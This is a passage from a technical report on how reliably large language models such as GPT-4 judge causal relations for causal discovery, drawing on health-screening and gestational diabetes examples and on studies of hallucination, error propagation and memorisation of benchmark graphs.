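| Diastolic → systolic | 0.998 | 0.001–0.999 |
| Age → diastolic | 0.001 | 0.019–0.926 |
| Age → LDL | 0.002 | 0.013–0.517 |

HbA1c definitely does not affect age, as long as "age" means time since birth. If the column instead held a "biological age" calculated partly from blood sugar, HbA1c would affect it. Takayama and colleagues gave GPT-4 made-up results in which the effect of HbA1c on age had a strength from −2 to 2 or a bootstrap probability from 0 to 1. Its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether HbA1c affects age stayed below 0.00001 throughout.

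There is no definite answer about which way the arrow between BMI and waist circumference should point. Both usually fall when someone loses body fat, and it is hard to think of a treatment that changes BMI only by changing waist circumference first. The natural graph has arrows from body fat to each of them, which makes body fat a hidden confounder in this dataset. GPT-4 answered "yes" to both directions, but those answers contradict each other only if the graph can't contain loops, a condition that the prompt templates don't mention. The answers fit the graph poorly, but it would be unfair to call them hallucinations.

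Systolic and diastolic pressure are two readings of the same pressure wave. *Contribution of the Arterial System and the Heart to Blood Pressure* describes a simulation that calculates both from the properties of the heart and arteries. When only the arteries aged, from 20 to 80 years, systolic pressure rose from 100 to 122 mmHg and diastolic pressure fell from 76 to 55. When the heart adapted as well, systolic pressure reached 151 and diastolic pressure fell only to 69. A causal graph that included these heart and artery properties might therefore need no arrow between the two pressures.

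Whether systolic pressure affects diastolic pressure also depends on the timescale. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pressure damages the artery walls and makes them stiffer, which would affect both readings years later. The question therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies the period and the other variables in the graph. GPT-4 nevertheless gave firm answers in opposite directions. With the coefficient prompt, diastolic → systolic had a probability of 0.959 and the reverse had 0.140. With the combined prompt, the values were 0.001 and 0.985. "Overclaim" fairly describes these answers, because they are firm answers to an open question.

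Age definitely affects diastolic pressure, but the direction of the effect changes during life. Cheng and colleagues analysed 71,468 health check-ups from a hospital in Guangdong, China, and classed diastolic pressure above 90 mmHg as high.

| Age | Men with high diastolic pressure | Women with high diastolic pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| 40–49 | 13.8% | 4.3% |
| 50–59 | 19.0% | 9.4% |
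| 60–69 | 18.9% | 9.0% |
| 70–79 | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| 80 and over | 7.5% | 3.6% |

The usual explanation for the later fall is that the aorta, the body's main artery, stiffens with age. It then holds less blood at the end of each heartbeat and recoils less strongly, so the pressure between beats drops. These figures compare different people at each age, so differences between generations could explain some of the pattern. But studies that followed the same people found a similar pattern. According to *Promoting healthy cardiovascular aging*, the Framingham Heart Study in the United States found that diastolic pressure increased until age 50 and fell slowly between 60 and 84.

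The size and timing of the change in diastolic pressure with age vary between populations. *Aging and hypertension among the global poor* reports that average diastolic pressure fell in a group of mature adults in Malawi as they aged from 2013 to 2017. *Inflammation and Infection Do Not Promote Arterial Aging* found that average diastolic pressure was 9% higher in women in their 70s than in women in their 20s among the Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon. Getz, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Blood Pressure Changes During Aging and Menopause Among Forager‐Horticulturalists*, found that diastolic pressure declined less steeply with age after menopause in Tsimane women than in US women.

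Age clearly affects diastolic pressure, but the direction of the effect depends on the age range and the population. Over a range that includes both the rise and the fall, the two can partly cancel out, so a linear method may find a weak effect or none. One of GPT-4's published explanations describes the screening sample as aged 40 to 64, which spans the turning point. Even so, the arrow from age to diastolic pressure had a bootstrap probability of 1.000 in the full dataset. GPT-4 was also asked whether age had any impact, not whether pressure rose steadily with age. Its firm "no" missed an effect and was a hallucination by the definition above.

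The edge age → LDL cholesterol is hard to judge because of statins, which lower LDL. Doctors prescribe them more often to older people, and the screening data have no variable for medication. In an invented example, ageing from 45 to 60 raises LDL by 10 mg/dL in untreated people, and a quarter of people start a statin during those years, which lowers their LDL by 40 mg/dL. The average recorded change is 10 − 0.25 × 40 = 0 mg/dL, so age has no total effect on average recorded LDL even though it raises LDL biologically.

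The right answer therefore depends on whether the question concerns treated people, untreated people or everyone together. The same problem arises with blood pressure. Getz and colleagues excluded US participants taking medication for high blood pressure because the drugs would make their readings artificially low. This removes the drugs' effect from the comparison but restricts it to people not taking them.

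GPT-4's answer of 0.002 for age → LDL is hard to classify. It is wrong under Takayama and colleagues' rule that age affects every other variable. But the medical studies they cite concern BMI, blood pressure and HbA1c, so applying the rule to LDL is an extrapolation, which their full dataset doesn't support. Without information about medication, we can't tell whether GPT-4 missed an effect on the recorded values.

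### An early attempt to count hallucinations

Sng, Zhang and Mueller (2024), in *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery*, conducted what they call the first survey of hallucinations in language models used for causal discovery. They ran the PC algorithm on a life-expectancy dataset with nine variables, such as the violent crime rate and the number of primary care physicians per head. The algorithm produced a graph with 18 edges, one of them undirected. For each edge, they then asked six models about the two variables it connected, A and B.

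For each edge between A and B, each model gave ten ratings from 1 to 4, where 4 meant a strong or very likely effect. Two general ratings covered whether changing A changes B and whether changing B changes A. The other eight covered every combination of higher or lower A causing higher or lower B, and the same in reverse.

For each edge, Sng and colleagues derived one verdict from the general ratings and another from the specific ones. The verdict was "causality" if the ratings were strong and one direction was stronger. It was "no causality" if the two directions were equal or both weak. They scored the model as hallucinating on an edge if its two verdicts contradicted each other. For example, GPT-3.5's general ratings indicated that the violent crime rate caused another variable, but its specific ratings for the same pair favoured neither direction. This score measures only what Huang and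 colleagues call logical inconsistency.

| Model | Edges scored as hallucinated, out of 18 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 55.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12 | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13 | 72.2% |

The average was 50%. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current models. They are also imprecise, since a single edge changes a model's rate by 5.6 percentage points. Sng and colleagues call for repeated experiments on more datasets.

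The more lasting problem is that the measure doesn't test whether an answer is true. A model that consistently rated HbA1c as a strong cause of age would have a hallucination rate of zero on that edge. In the published results, GPT-4's verdict on the edge between the variables labelled V6 and V7 was "no causality" and Gemini's was "causality", but neither counted as a hallucination. On 7 of the 18 edges, including this one, at least two models that passed the test reached opposite verdicts. If the question had a definite answer, at least one of them was wrong each time, and the measure missed the error.

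The measure can also count sound knowledge as hallucination. A model might strongly agree that changing age changes diastolic pressure, yet give weak ratings to both "higher age causes higher pressure" and "higher age causes lower pressure", because each is true for only part of life. The general verdict would then be "causality" and the specific one "no causality", which the measure treats as a hallucination. Something similar may have happened on the edge between V5 and V3, where all six models failed. When every model contradicts itself on the same pair, the wording of the questions or the rating scale may be at fault. The true share of wrong judgements could therefore be higher or lower than the 50% average.

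The nine variables form 36 pairs, but the survey asked the models only about the 18 that the PC algorithm had connected, so it can't show which effects they would have missed or invented among the other 18. The algorithm's graph can't serve as a reference, since it may contain the errors that the models were supposed to catch. Sng and colleagues also tested retrieval and a debate between models as remedies, using the same measure. They acknowledge that fewer hallucinations in the debate don't imply accurate causal judgements, and they suggest repeating the debate on a dataset whose true graph is known.

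## What one wrong judgement does to the graph and to an effect estimate

A hallucination rate measures the share of wrong answers but not how much harm each one does. Depending on which arrow is wrong, an error can leave an effect estimate almost unchanged, inflate it or reduce it to zero. The data can expose some of these errors, but others produce a graph that fits the data as well as the true graph does.

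### Two errors in a graph of three variables

The numbers in this example are invented. Age, BMI and HbA1c are all in standard deviations, there are no hidden confounders, and the true graph has three arrows:

- age → BMI, with strength 0.3
- age → HbA1c, with strength 0.4
- BMI → HbA1c, with strength 0.2

The correlation between BMI and HbA1c is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32. Of this, 0.2 is the effect of BMI, and 0.12 arises because age raises both. An analyst with the true graph therefore adjusts for age and gets 0.2.

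Suppose a language model's answer forbids age → HbA1c, and the other two arrows stay. The graph is now age → BMI → HbA1c. Age no longer looks like a confounder, so the analyst doesn't adjust for it, and the estimated effect of BMI is the whole correlation of 0.32, which is 60% too high. The total effect of age on HbA1c appears to be 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.10, when it is actually 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.46.

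Suppose instead that the model gets age right but reverses the arrow between BMI and HbA1c. No path now leads from BMI to HbA1c, so the predicted benefit of lowering BMI is zero.

| | True graph | Age → HbA1c missing | BMI → HbA1c reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of BMI on HbA1c | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Effect of HbA1c on BMI | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Total effect of age on HbA1c | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
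| Structural Hamming distance | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A weight-loss programme that lowers BMI by half a standard deviation would lower HbA1c by 0.10, but the graph with the missing arrow predicts a drop of 0.16 and the graph with the reversed arrow predicts no change. A health service might pay too much for the programme if it relied on the first estimate, or cancel it if it relied on the second.

Both graphs differ from the true graph by one arrow, so the structural Hamming distance doesn't distinguish them. Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* that the number of wrong arrows doesn't limit the error in an effect estimate unless something restricts the paths or their strengths. In the example, the missing arrow adds 0.12 to the estimate whatever the true effect of BMI is. If that effect were 0.02,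 the estimate would be 0.14, seven times the true value.

More data doesn't correct either error. With 1,000 records, the 95% confidence interval around the wrong estimate of 0.32 runs from about 0.26 to 0.38. With all 123,151 records in the screening dataset, it runs from 0.315 to 0.325, so the analyst becomes more confident in the wrong estimate. Bootstrapping doesn't help either if every resample has to obey the same constraint.

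In Takayama and colleagues' screening test, GPT-4 with the coefficient prompt produced the constraints for the missing-arrow case. It forbade age → HbA1c, forced BMI → HbA1c and left age → BMI unconstrained. The size of the resulting bias depends on the true strengths of these arrows, which nobody knows.

### One wrong arrow can lead to another

In *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2023) worked out which wrong arrows do the most damage when an analyst forces them into a graph. They assumed plenty of data and an algorithm that searches for the graph with the best score. Adding an arrow must improve the score if the two variables are still dependent when the existing causes are held fixed, and worsen it if they are independent.

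They proved that two kinds of error each add a wrong arrow but leave the rest of the graph unchanged, apart from arrows that the data could point either way. One is an arrow between two variables that don't affect each other, directly or indirectly. The other is an indirect effect drawn as a direct one. In a linear model, the estimated strength of such an arrow tends towards zero as the sample grows, provided the true causes are in the regression, so an analyst who looks at the strengths may see that the arrow represents no direct effect.

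Reversed arrows can do more damage. Suppose age affects HbA1c only through BMI, so the true graph is age → BMI → HbA1c, but the analyst forces HbA1c → BMI. If age → BMI stays, both arrows point into BMI, and the graph implies that age and HbA1c are independent. They are correlated in the data, so the algorithm adds a second wrong arrow, between age and HbA1c, to improve the score.

Chen and colleagues' proofs cover only forced arrows, so they don't apply to a wrongly forbidden one such as age → HbA1c. As the worked example showed, wrongly forbidding an arrow can also affect the rest of the graph, because the estimated effect of BMI then includes part of the effect of age.

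### Which errors the data can expose

The graph with the missing arrow makes a prediction that an analyst can test. If age affects HbA1c only through BMI, the two should be unrelated among people with the same BMI. The partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after holding BMI fixed, should therefore be zero. In the example it is

(0.46 − 0.3 × 0.32) / √((1 − 0.3²)(1 − 0.32²)) ≈ 0.40.

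With 1,000 records, chance would rarely produce a partial correlation above about 0.06, so a check of fit easily detects this error. A weaker missing effect that left a partial correlation of 0.03 would usually go undetected in a sample of that size.

The check also has to test the right pair of variables. Each fit measure that Takayama and colleagues reported combines all pairs into one number, so it doesn't show which arrow is missing. CFI and RMSEA were worst for the coefficient prompt, which forbade age → HbA1c, but they were still acceptable. Testing the partial correlation for every absent arrow would be more informative.

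The reversed arrow is harder to detect from the data. The true graph and the reversed one both connect all three pairs of variables, so neither implies any independence, and they are Markov equivalent. For example, the correlation between age and BMI is 0.3. In the reversed graph, age has a direct effect of 0.194 on BMI and an indirect effect of 0.46 × 0.231 through HbA1c, which also add up to 0.3. The other two correlations match as well. With Gaussian noise, BIC therefore gives both graphs the same score at any sample size.

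Mohsin and colleagues show that for such a pair of models, no rule based only on the data can guarantee fewer errors than a coin toss. A language model can help because variable names contain information that the correlations lack. On five standard test networks, the F1 score for arrows was 0.083 higher when Claude Opus 4.5 chose the directions than when coin tosses did. But the data cannot reveal the language model's mistakes on the arrows where its help is most valuable.

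Non-Gaussian methods such as DirectLiNGAM may in principle be able to distinguish BMI → HbA1c from its reverse. But a forced order overrides DirectLiNGAM's test of direction, so the analyst has to run the algorithm without the constraint as well and compare the results.

In the screening study, DirectLiNGAM, run on all 123,151 records without prior knowledge, drew HbA1c → BMI in every resample. With the question-only prompt, GPT-4 gave BMI → HbA1c a probability of 0.998 and the reverse 0.000. At least one of them is wrong. Excess weight makes the body less sensitive to insulin, which supports GPT-4's answer, and unrecorded factors such as diet and diabetes medication could have misled DirectLiNGAM. The disagreement shows that this pair needs an expert's attention, but it doesn't settle the direction.

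Contradictions between the model's answers are another possible warning sign. With the bootstrap prompt, GPT-4 forced both BMI → HbA1c, at 0.982, and HbA1c → BMI, at 0.996. A loop check finds this immediately. But the repair relies on BIC, which can't determine which direction to keep if the two candidate graphs are equivalent.

Reversing a single arrow often creates no loop. In the worked example, HbA1c → BMI is compatible with both arrows from age, so the wrong graph contains no contradictions. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) notes that incorrect expert knowledge doesn't always cause an inconsistency, so methods that search for inconsistencies may miss it.

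Chen and colleagues use a different sign of a wrong judgement, a triangle in the graph. A reversed arrow tends to create one, as it did when the algorithm added an arrow between age and HbA1c. Their procedure flags every forced arrow in a triangle, reverses it and runs the search again. In their tests it removed about 60% of the wrong judgements and kept 90% of the correct ones. But true graphs contain triangles too. The true graph in the worked example is one, so the procedure would also flag the correct arrow from BMI to HbA1c.

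### How errors add up

Seven screening variables require 42 judgements. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is 42 × 0.05 = 2.1. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all 42 judgements are right is 0.95⁴² ≈ 0.12, so the chance of at least one error is 88%.

| Variables | Judgements | Expected errors at 5% | Chance of at least one | Error rate needed for a 95% chance of none |
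|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42 | 2.1 | 88% | about 1 in 800 |
| 20 | 380 | 19 | over 99.99% | about 1 in 7,400 |

A judgement that leaves an arrow unknown does no direct harm, but the question-only prompt produced only three of these. The chance of at least one error among its 39 firm answers is still 86%.

A single error matters because a graph must satisfy every hard constraint. Mohsin and colleagues point out that the true graph can be lost every time even when the error rate is low. If an analyst accepts 20 judgements and one is wrong, the error rate is only 5%, but no graph that satisfies all 20 is the true one. Correct judgements don't guarantee finding the true graph either. When these researchers assembled sets of candidate graphs from data, the true graph was in the set in only 3 of 80 planned tasks. Constraints can narrow such a set, but they cannot restore a graph that the algorithm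 has already excluded.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. One misconception about HbA1c could affect all twelve judgements that involve it, and one misleading sentence in a prompt could affect every pair. Correlation of this kind makes errors cluster but doesn't change their expected number. Suppose, as an extreme invented example, that the 42 judgements form seven blocks of six, one for each cause, and each block has a 5% chance of being entirely wrong. The expected number of errors is still 2.1, but errors come in groups of six.

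| | Independent errors | Errors in blocks of six |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | 88% | 30% |
| Chance of six or more errors | 2% | 30% |

Correlated errors therefore make both a perfect set of answers and a badly wrong graph more likely. They also weaken the common safeguard of comparing one answer with the others. If the model wrongly forbids both age → BMI and age → HbA1c, its answers agree with each other, and the graph shows age affecting nothing.

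In the screening test, GPT-4's probabilities for four of the six effects of age fell when the prompt included results from the faulty first run. The arrow-list, bootstrap and coefficient prompts all included these results, and each lowered the probabilities for BMI, SBP, HbA1c and waist circumference. The probability for waist circumference, for example, fell from 0.353 to between 0.043 and 0.099. The probabilities for diastolic pressure and LDL started near zero and rose. The shared fall would be likely if a single faulty result influenced several judgements, but one dataset can't show how strong this correlation usually is.

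### A graph for gestational diabetes

Expert review can catch errors that the data can't reveal, but the work grows with the number of pairs. Takayama and colleagues recommend it for small systems and consider it impractical for large ones. *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus* (Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) is a hospital study in Ireland of 1,808 women with gestational diabetes, which is high blood sugar that begins in pregnancy. Its graphs had 62 variables, so reviewing every pair in both directions would require 3,782 judgements.

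They gave GPT-4 only the names of the variables and had it build a draft graph step by step. The draft then went through two checks:

1. The researchers searched the medical literature for evidence on the proposed arrows. They found strong support for some, such as smoking → pregnancy complications, and excluded those with limited or inconclusive evidence.
2. Two clinical specialists independently reviewed the proposed arrows, with a summary of the literature where one was available. They then met to settle their disagreements.

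For example, the specialists removed the arrow from a previous large baby to diabetes because they were concerned about causal direction and confounding. A large baby can be a sign that the mother already had high blood sugar, so the arrow may have reflected a reversed or confounded effect, which a check of fit can miss.

Reviewing a list of proposed arrows is much quicker than answering 3,782 questions, but it catches invented and reversed effects better than missed ones, because an arrow that GPT-4 never proposed isn't on the list. Zahoor and colleagues don't describe a systematic search for omissions. They give examples of removed arrows but no count, so the study provides no error rate for GPT-4's draft.

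The finished graph served mainly as a reference for scoring 20 causal discovery algorithms, not as a constraint, and none of the algorithms had access to it. Agreement was very low, with a best F1 score of 0.16. LiNGAM found none of the reference arrows but still had the lowest structural Hamming distance, 32.2, because it drew so few arrows.

Low agreement doesn't show which side was wrong. The literature strongly supported an arrow from ethnicity to diabetes, but only one algorithm drew it. Seventeen drew an arrow from the unborn baby's abdominal circumference to its growth, which the literature review had flagged as weakly supported. The sample was small for 62 variables, and some variables were missing for over 70% of the women, so the algorithms had little data to learn from. But any wrong arrow that survived the review would also have lowered agreement for every algorithm that correctly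 left it out.

The researchers also used the graph to simulate interventions and to test which variables most influenced two outcomes, injury to the mother and the baby's admission to intensive care. They did the same with a second graph, which combined the arrows that at least four of the 20 algorithms had found. The two graphs showed similar patterns for the effect of birth weight on admission to intensive care, but only the combined graph gave usable estimates for pregnancy complications.

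One of those estimates appears to rest on a reversed arrow. The combined graph has an arrow from birth weight to pregnancy complications, and in the simulation a low birth weight raised the rate of complications by 33 percentage points. But these complications include pre-eclampsia, a disorder involving high blood pressure that usually develops before the birth and can restrict the baby's growth, so the effect probably runs mainly from complications to birth weight. The arrow came from the algorithms, not GPT-4, and it disappeared when the researchers required six algorithms to agree instead of four.

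## Memorisation and what a correct answer proves

Before GPT-4 was given any statistics from the screening data, it put the probability that age affects HbA1c at 0.986. The answer is correct, but it probably appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, so it provides little evidence of how the model would judge a pair of variables that nobody has written about. Memorisation means reproducing content from the training data instead of inferring an answer. Whether it matters depends on what the model has memorised.

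### Four sources of a correct answer

| Source | Example | Does success carry over to new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a benchmark's graph | The model has read a published test graph and repeats its arrows | No |
| Recall of a dataset | The model has read the records, or an analysis of them | No |
| Recall of a medical fact | A textbook states that HbA1c rises with age | Yes, if the fact holds for the new group and variables |
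| Inference | No text states the relation, and the model works it out from other facts | Yes, if the reasoning is sound |

A benchmark is a public test that researchers use to compare methods. Recalling its graph or data makes the test invalid, because neither helps with other datasets. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and gets a share q of the others right. Its score is m + (1 − m)q, but on a new dataset, where m is zero, its score is q. A benchmark score of 0.93 could mean that the model memorised nothing and q is 0.93, or that it memorised 90% of the answers and q is 0.30.

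Models sometimes recall datasets. Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 part of a data table from the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a public collection of paired variables with known causal directions. GPT-4 could reproduce 61% of the rest, according to *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024). Takayama and colleagues credit the weather data in their public tests to the paper on that collection, so recall could have helped GPT-4 on that data.

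Recalling a medical fact is different from recalling the causal graph of a published dataset, because the fact is just as useful for an unpublished dataset. A researcher who asks a cardiologist whether BMI affects blood pressure also doesn't expect the cardiologist to work it out from first principles.

Recalling a fact and inferring one are not sharply distinct. Suppose no text said that age affects HbA1c, but separate texts said that ageing reduces insulin sensitivity, that lower insulin sensitivity raises blood sugar, and that HbA1c reflects average blood sugar. A model that combined these facts to conclude that age affects HbA1c would be making an inference, even though it had recalled each step.

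### How a familiar statement can mislead

A model can recall a true fact and still make a wrong causal judgement if it applies the fact where it doesn't hold. For example, LDL is commonly said to rise with age, but recorded LDL may not rise with age in a group where many older people take statins.

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether models accept familiar statements regardless of the evidence in the prompt. Each question gave a premise and asked whether a conclusion followed from it. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. They then replaced the premise with a random one about the same person and place, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion was still true and familiar, but it no longer followed from the premise.

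They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, and used the answer as a sign of whether the training text had contained it. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a conclusion if they had answered that it was true.

Word frequency had a similar effect. The same three models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a conclusion wrongly when the premise used a rarer phrase than the conclusion. Relying on frequency often gives the right answer, because rare words tend to be more specific and a specific statement often implies a general one, as sprinting implies running. But frequency has no direct connection with meaning, so this shortcut fails whenever the rarer phrase isn't the more specific one.

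These experiments concern implication between sentences, not causation, and the models date from 2022 and 2023. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a more general mathematical account, which treats the frequencies in the training text as a prior. This prior can favour a common association even when the prompt supports a rarer one. By this account, a model might repeat the usual statement about LDL even when the prompt describes a group taking statins.

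However, a language model doesn't always favour familiar statements over information in the prompt. GPT-4 became less confident that age affects HbA1c when the prompt included misleading statistics, and a strong bias towards familiar statements would have prevented this.

### How often the training text states a relation

Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often the claim that age affects HbA1c appears in GPT-4's training text. Feng and colleagues therefore used OLMo-7b-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1, two smaller models whose developers had published the training text. Their study, *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, appeared at a conference in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 version.

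The researchers asked the models "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?" for two kinds of task. In one, the models had to identify the direction of relations from two large collections, ConceptNet and CauseNet. In the other, they had to judge every pair of variables in six published causal graphs, four of them small medical ones. The researchers also counted how often the training text contained the exact phrase "X causes Y", grouped the relations by this count, and compared each group's average count with its average F1 score.

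| Model and task | Linear correlation with F1 | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, six causal graphs | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| BLOOM, six causal graphs | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| OLMo, ConceptNet | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| OLMo, CauseNet | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| BLOOM, ConceptNet | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| BLOOM, CauseNet | 0.07 | 0.81 |

The rank correlation is high throughout, but it measures only whether groups with more mentions also score higher. The linear correlation is often much lower, so the score doesn't rise in proportion to the number of mentions. These figures compare group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual relations, so the number of mentions of a single pair of variables would predict the model's answer less well.

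Frequency could also be confounded with difficulty, since people may write more often about relations that are easy to judge. To address this, Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between nonexistent things with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", and inserted each relation 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into the documents they used to fine-tune (further train) OLMo. Scores again rose with the number of insertions, with a linear correlation of 0.94 for F1. Because invented words have no prior difficulty, repetition itself must have improved the answers.

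False statements in the training text make models less likely to confirm the correct relation. The phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" appears 99 times. On the six graphs, the correlation between the share of reversed statements and how often the models said "yes" to the correct relation was −0.83 for OLMo and −0.66 for BLOOM. In the experiment with invented words, Feng and colleagues inserted each correct relation 1,000 times and its reverse up to 1,000 times, and the correlation was −0.91.

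This is reassuring for well-known relations, because correct statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones in the two bodies of text. But a model trained this way learns what people have written, so it can also learn a widespread error.

Feng and colleagues also found that describing the situation in the prompt changes the answer. They had GPT-4o write scenarios that would strengthen or weaken each relation (good drainage, for example, weakens "rain causes flooding"), then asked the question again with a scenario included. In one set of relations, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 69% of the questions without a scenario, 92% with a strengthening one and 27% with a weakening one. Models can therefore depart from the general statement when the prompt describes an exception. For screening data, this is a reason to state the age range and any common medication in the prompt, although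 the researcher has to know which details matter.

### Do models recall the benchmark graphs?

Finding a benchmark in the training text doesn't prove that a model memorised it. Carlini and colleagues studied what drives memorisation in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), and the size of the model and the number of repetitions both matter, as Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, point out. Srivastava and colleagues tested recall more directly. They gave GPT-4 part of a published graph and asked for the rest, in three ways:

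1. From the dataset's name and some of its variables, list the remaining variables.
2. From the name, all the variables and some of the arrows, list the remaining arrows.
3. From the name and a piece of the graph, list the remaining variables and arrows.

The share of the graph given to GPT-4 ranged from none to 75%. The table gives the F1 scores for none, when GPT-4 saw only the name or, in the second test, the name and the variables.

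| Graph | Variables from name (test 1) | Arrows from name and variables (test 2) | Arrows from name (test 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Four recent expert graphs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The six named graphs are standard benchmarks. Asia, Cancer and Earthquake have only five to eight variables each, and GPT-4 listed all their arrows correctly once it had the variables. That result alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because the Cancer graph contains arrows such as smoking → cancer, which a doctor who had never seen the graph would also draw.

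Producing a graph from its name alone is much stronger evidence of memorisation. Nobody could work out from the word "Cancer" which five variables its creators had chosen, yet GPT-4 reproduced all the variables and arrows. It couldn't do this for Asia, but it completed that graph perfectly when given two of the eight variables. For the larger Child and Alarm graphs, it could list every variable but few of the arrows.

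The four recent graphs come from papers published after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version used. Two describe the course of COVID-19, one Alzheimer's disease and one bus delays in Sweden. The scores of zero fit a model that had never seen these graphs. However, when Srivastava and colleagues supplied half or more of a graph, some scores for the remaining variables were high, reaching 1.00 on the smaller COVID-19 graph. Memorisation is very unlikely there, so GPT-4 must have been able to guess those variables from the rest. High scores on the old benchmarks are therefore convincing evidence of memorisation only when the prompt revealed very little of the graph.

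The zeros in the second test are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 listed no correct arrows for the Alzheimer's graph even with all its variables in the prompt. A different method, which prompts the model to list the effects of one variable at a time, had an F1 score of about 0.55 on the same graph. GPT-4 evidently had some information about these variables that the recall test didn't bring out. It may have declined to answer about an unfamiliar dataset, or listed arrows in a form that didn't match, and in either case the zero doesn't measure its knowledge of the variables.

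### Why scores fall on new graphs

Srivastava and colleagues also applied the one-variable-at-a-time method to the Asia graph, where the F1 score was 0.93, compared with 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. Combining the model's Alzheimer's graph with the PC algorithm raised the score to 0.67. They simulated the data for this last test from the expert graphs, so it had no hidden confounders, and real records would be harder for PC.

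The fall from 0.93 to 0.54 fits the idea that memorisation inflates benchmark scores, but some of it comes from the Alzheimer's graph being harder. Asia is a small textbook example with eight arrows. The Alzheimer's graph has 19 arrows among 11 variables, and its reference keeps every arrow that at least two of five experts supported. Srivastava and colleagues note that these experts disagreed substantially, so an individual expert might also score well below 0.93. Without a human score on both graphs, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from lost recall and how much from the added difficulty.

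A later comparison suggests that difficulty matters. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 came out after the new graphs, so their training data could have included them. GPT-4 Turbo did better than the older GPT-4 on the Alzheimer's graph but slightly worse on the smaller COVID-19 graph. Srivastava and colleagues think these graphs would appear too rarely in the training text for a model to memorise them, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' findings on repetition.

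Wrong answers also help show whether a model has memorised a graph, because a model that had memorised it exactly would make few mistakes. In Takayama and colleagues' test on the public Sachs data, the constraints from the question-only prompt allowed 21 arrows, only 10 of which were among the 19 in the reference graph. GPT-4 was therefore not copying the full graph, although it could have remembered parts of it.

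### Studies that found no sign of recall

Some researchers have tested their own methods for memorisation and concluded that it doesn't explain their results. KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, had GPT-5.2 draft a graph from descriptions of the variables, and then revise it in the light of statistical tests on the data. They work at Causify AI, the company that develops the method. They ran four checks:

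- They gave GPT-5.2 part of a distinctive sentence from each benchmark's paper and asked it to continue. It wrote plausible but incorrect endings.
- They asked it to name the paper that had used a given set of variables. It couldn't, or it named the wrong paper.
- They replaced the variable names in a chemical plant dataset with X1, X2 and so on, and removed the descriptions. The F1 score fell from 0.21 to 0.07.
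- They gave the variables in the other datasets neutral names and reworded their descriptions. The score on a set of weather station measurements was 0.79, compared with 0.75 before. It fell on a dataset about computer messaging, from 0.42 to 0.33 in one version and from 0.61 to 0.49 in another.

The first two checks can reveal memorisation but can't rule it out, because a model may have memorised the arrows of a graph without being able to quote the paper or name its source. The third check can't distinguish reasoning from recall. A model would do badly with X1 and X2 in place of the variable descriptions whether it relied on those descriptions to reason about the graph or to recall it. The lower score therefore excludes only a memory of the graph under the labels X1 and X2.

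Rewording is the best of the four because it keeps the meaning and removes most of the wording that could trigger recall. The weather result is good evidence that GPT-5.2 didn't depend on the exact text of the benchmark. But the final graphs also drew on statistical tests, so the scores don't measure the model's judgements alone. Rewording also doesn't prevent recall of general facts, since a model that has read that sunlight warms the air will recognise this fact in any wording.

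Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, ran a similar check on the standard benchmarks. They had OpenAI's o3 model draw each graph in one step, then repeated the test with only the variable names, with only the descriptions, or with the variables in random order. The table gives each graph's structural Hamming distance from the reference graph. An empty graph's distance would equal the number of arrows in the reference.

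| Benchmark | Arrows in reference | Full information | Names only | Descriptions only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cancer | 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Child | 25 | 21.6 | 27.3 | 31.3 | 24.8 |
| Insurance | 52 | 35.6 | 41.3 | 44.3 | 37.4 |
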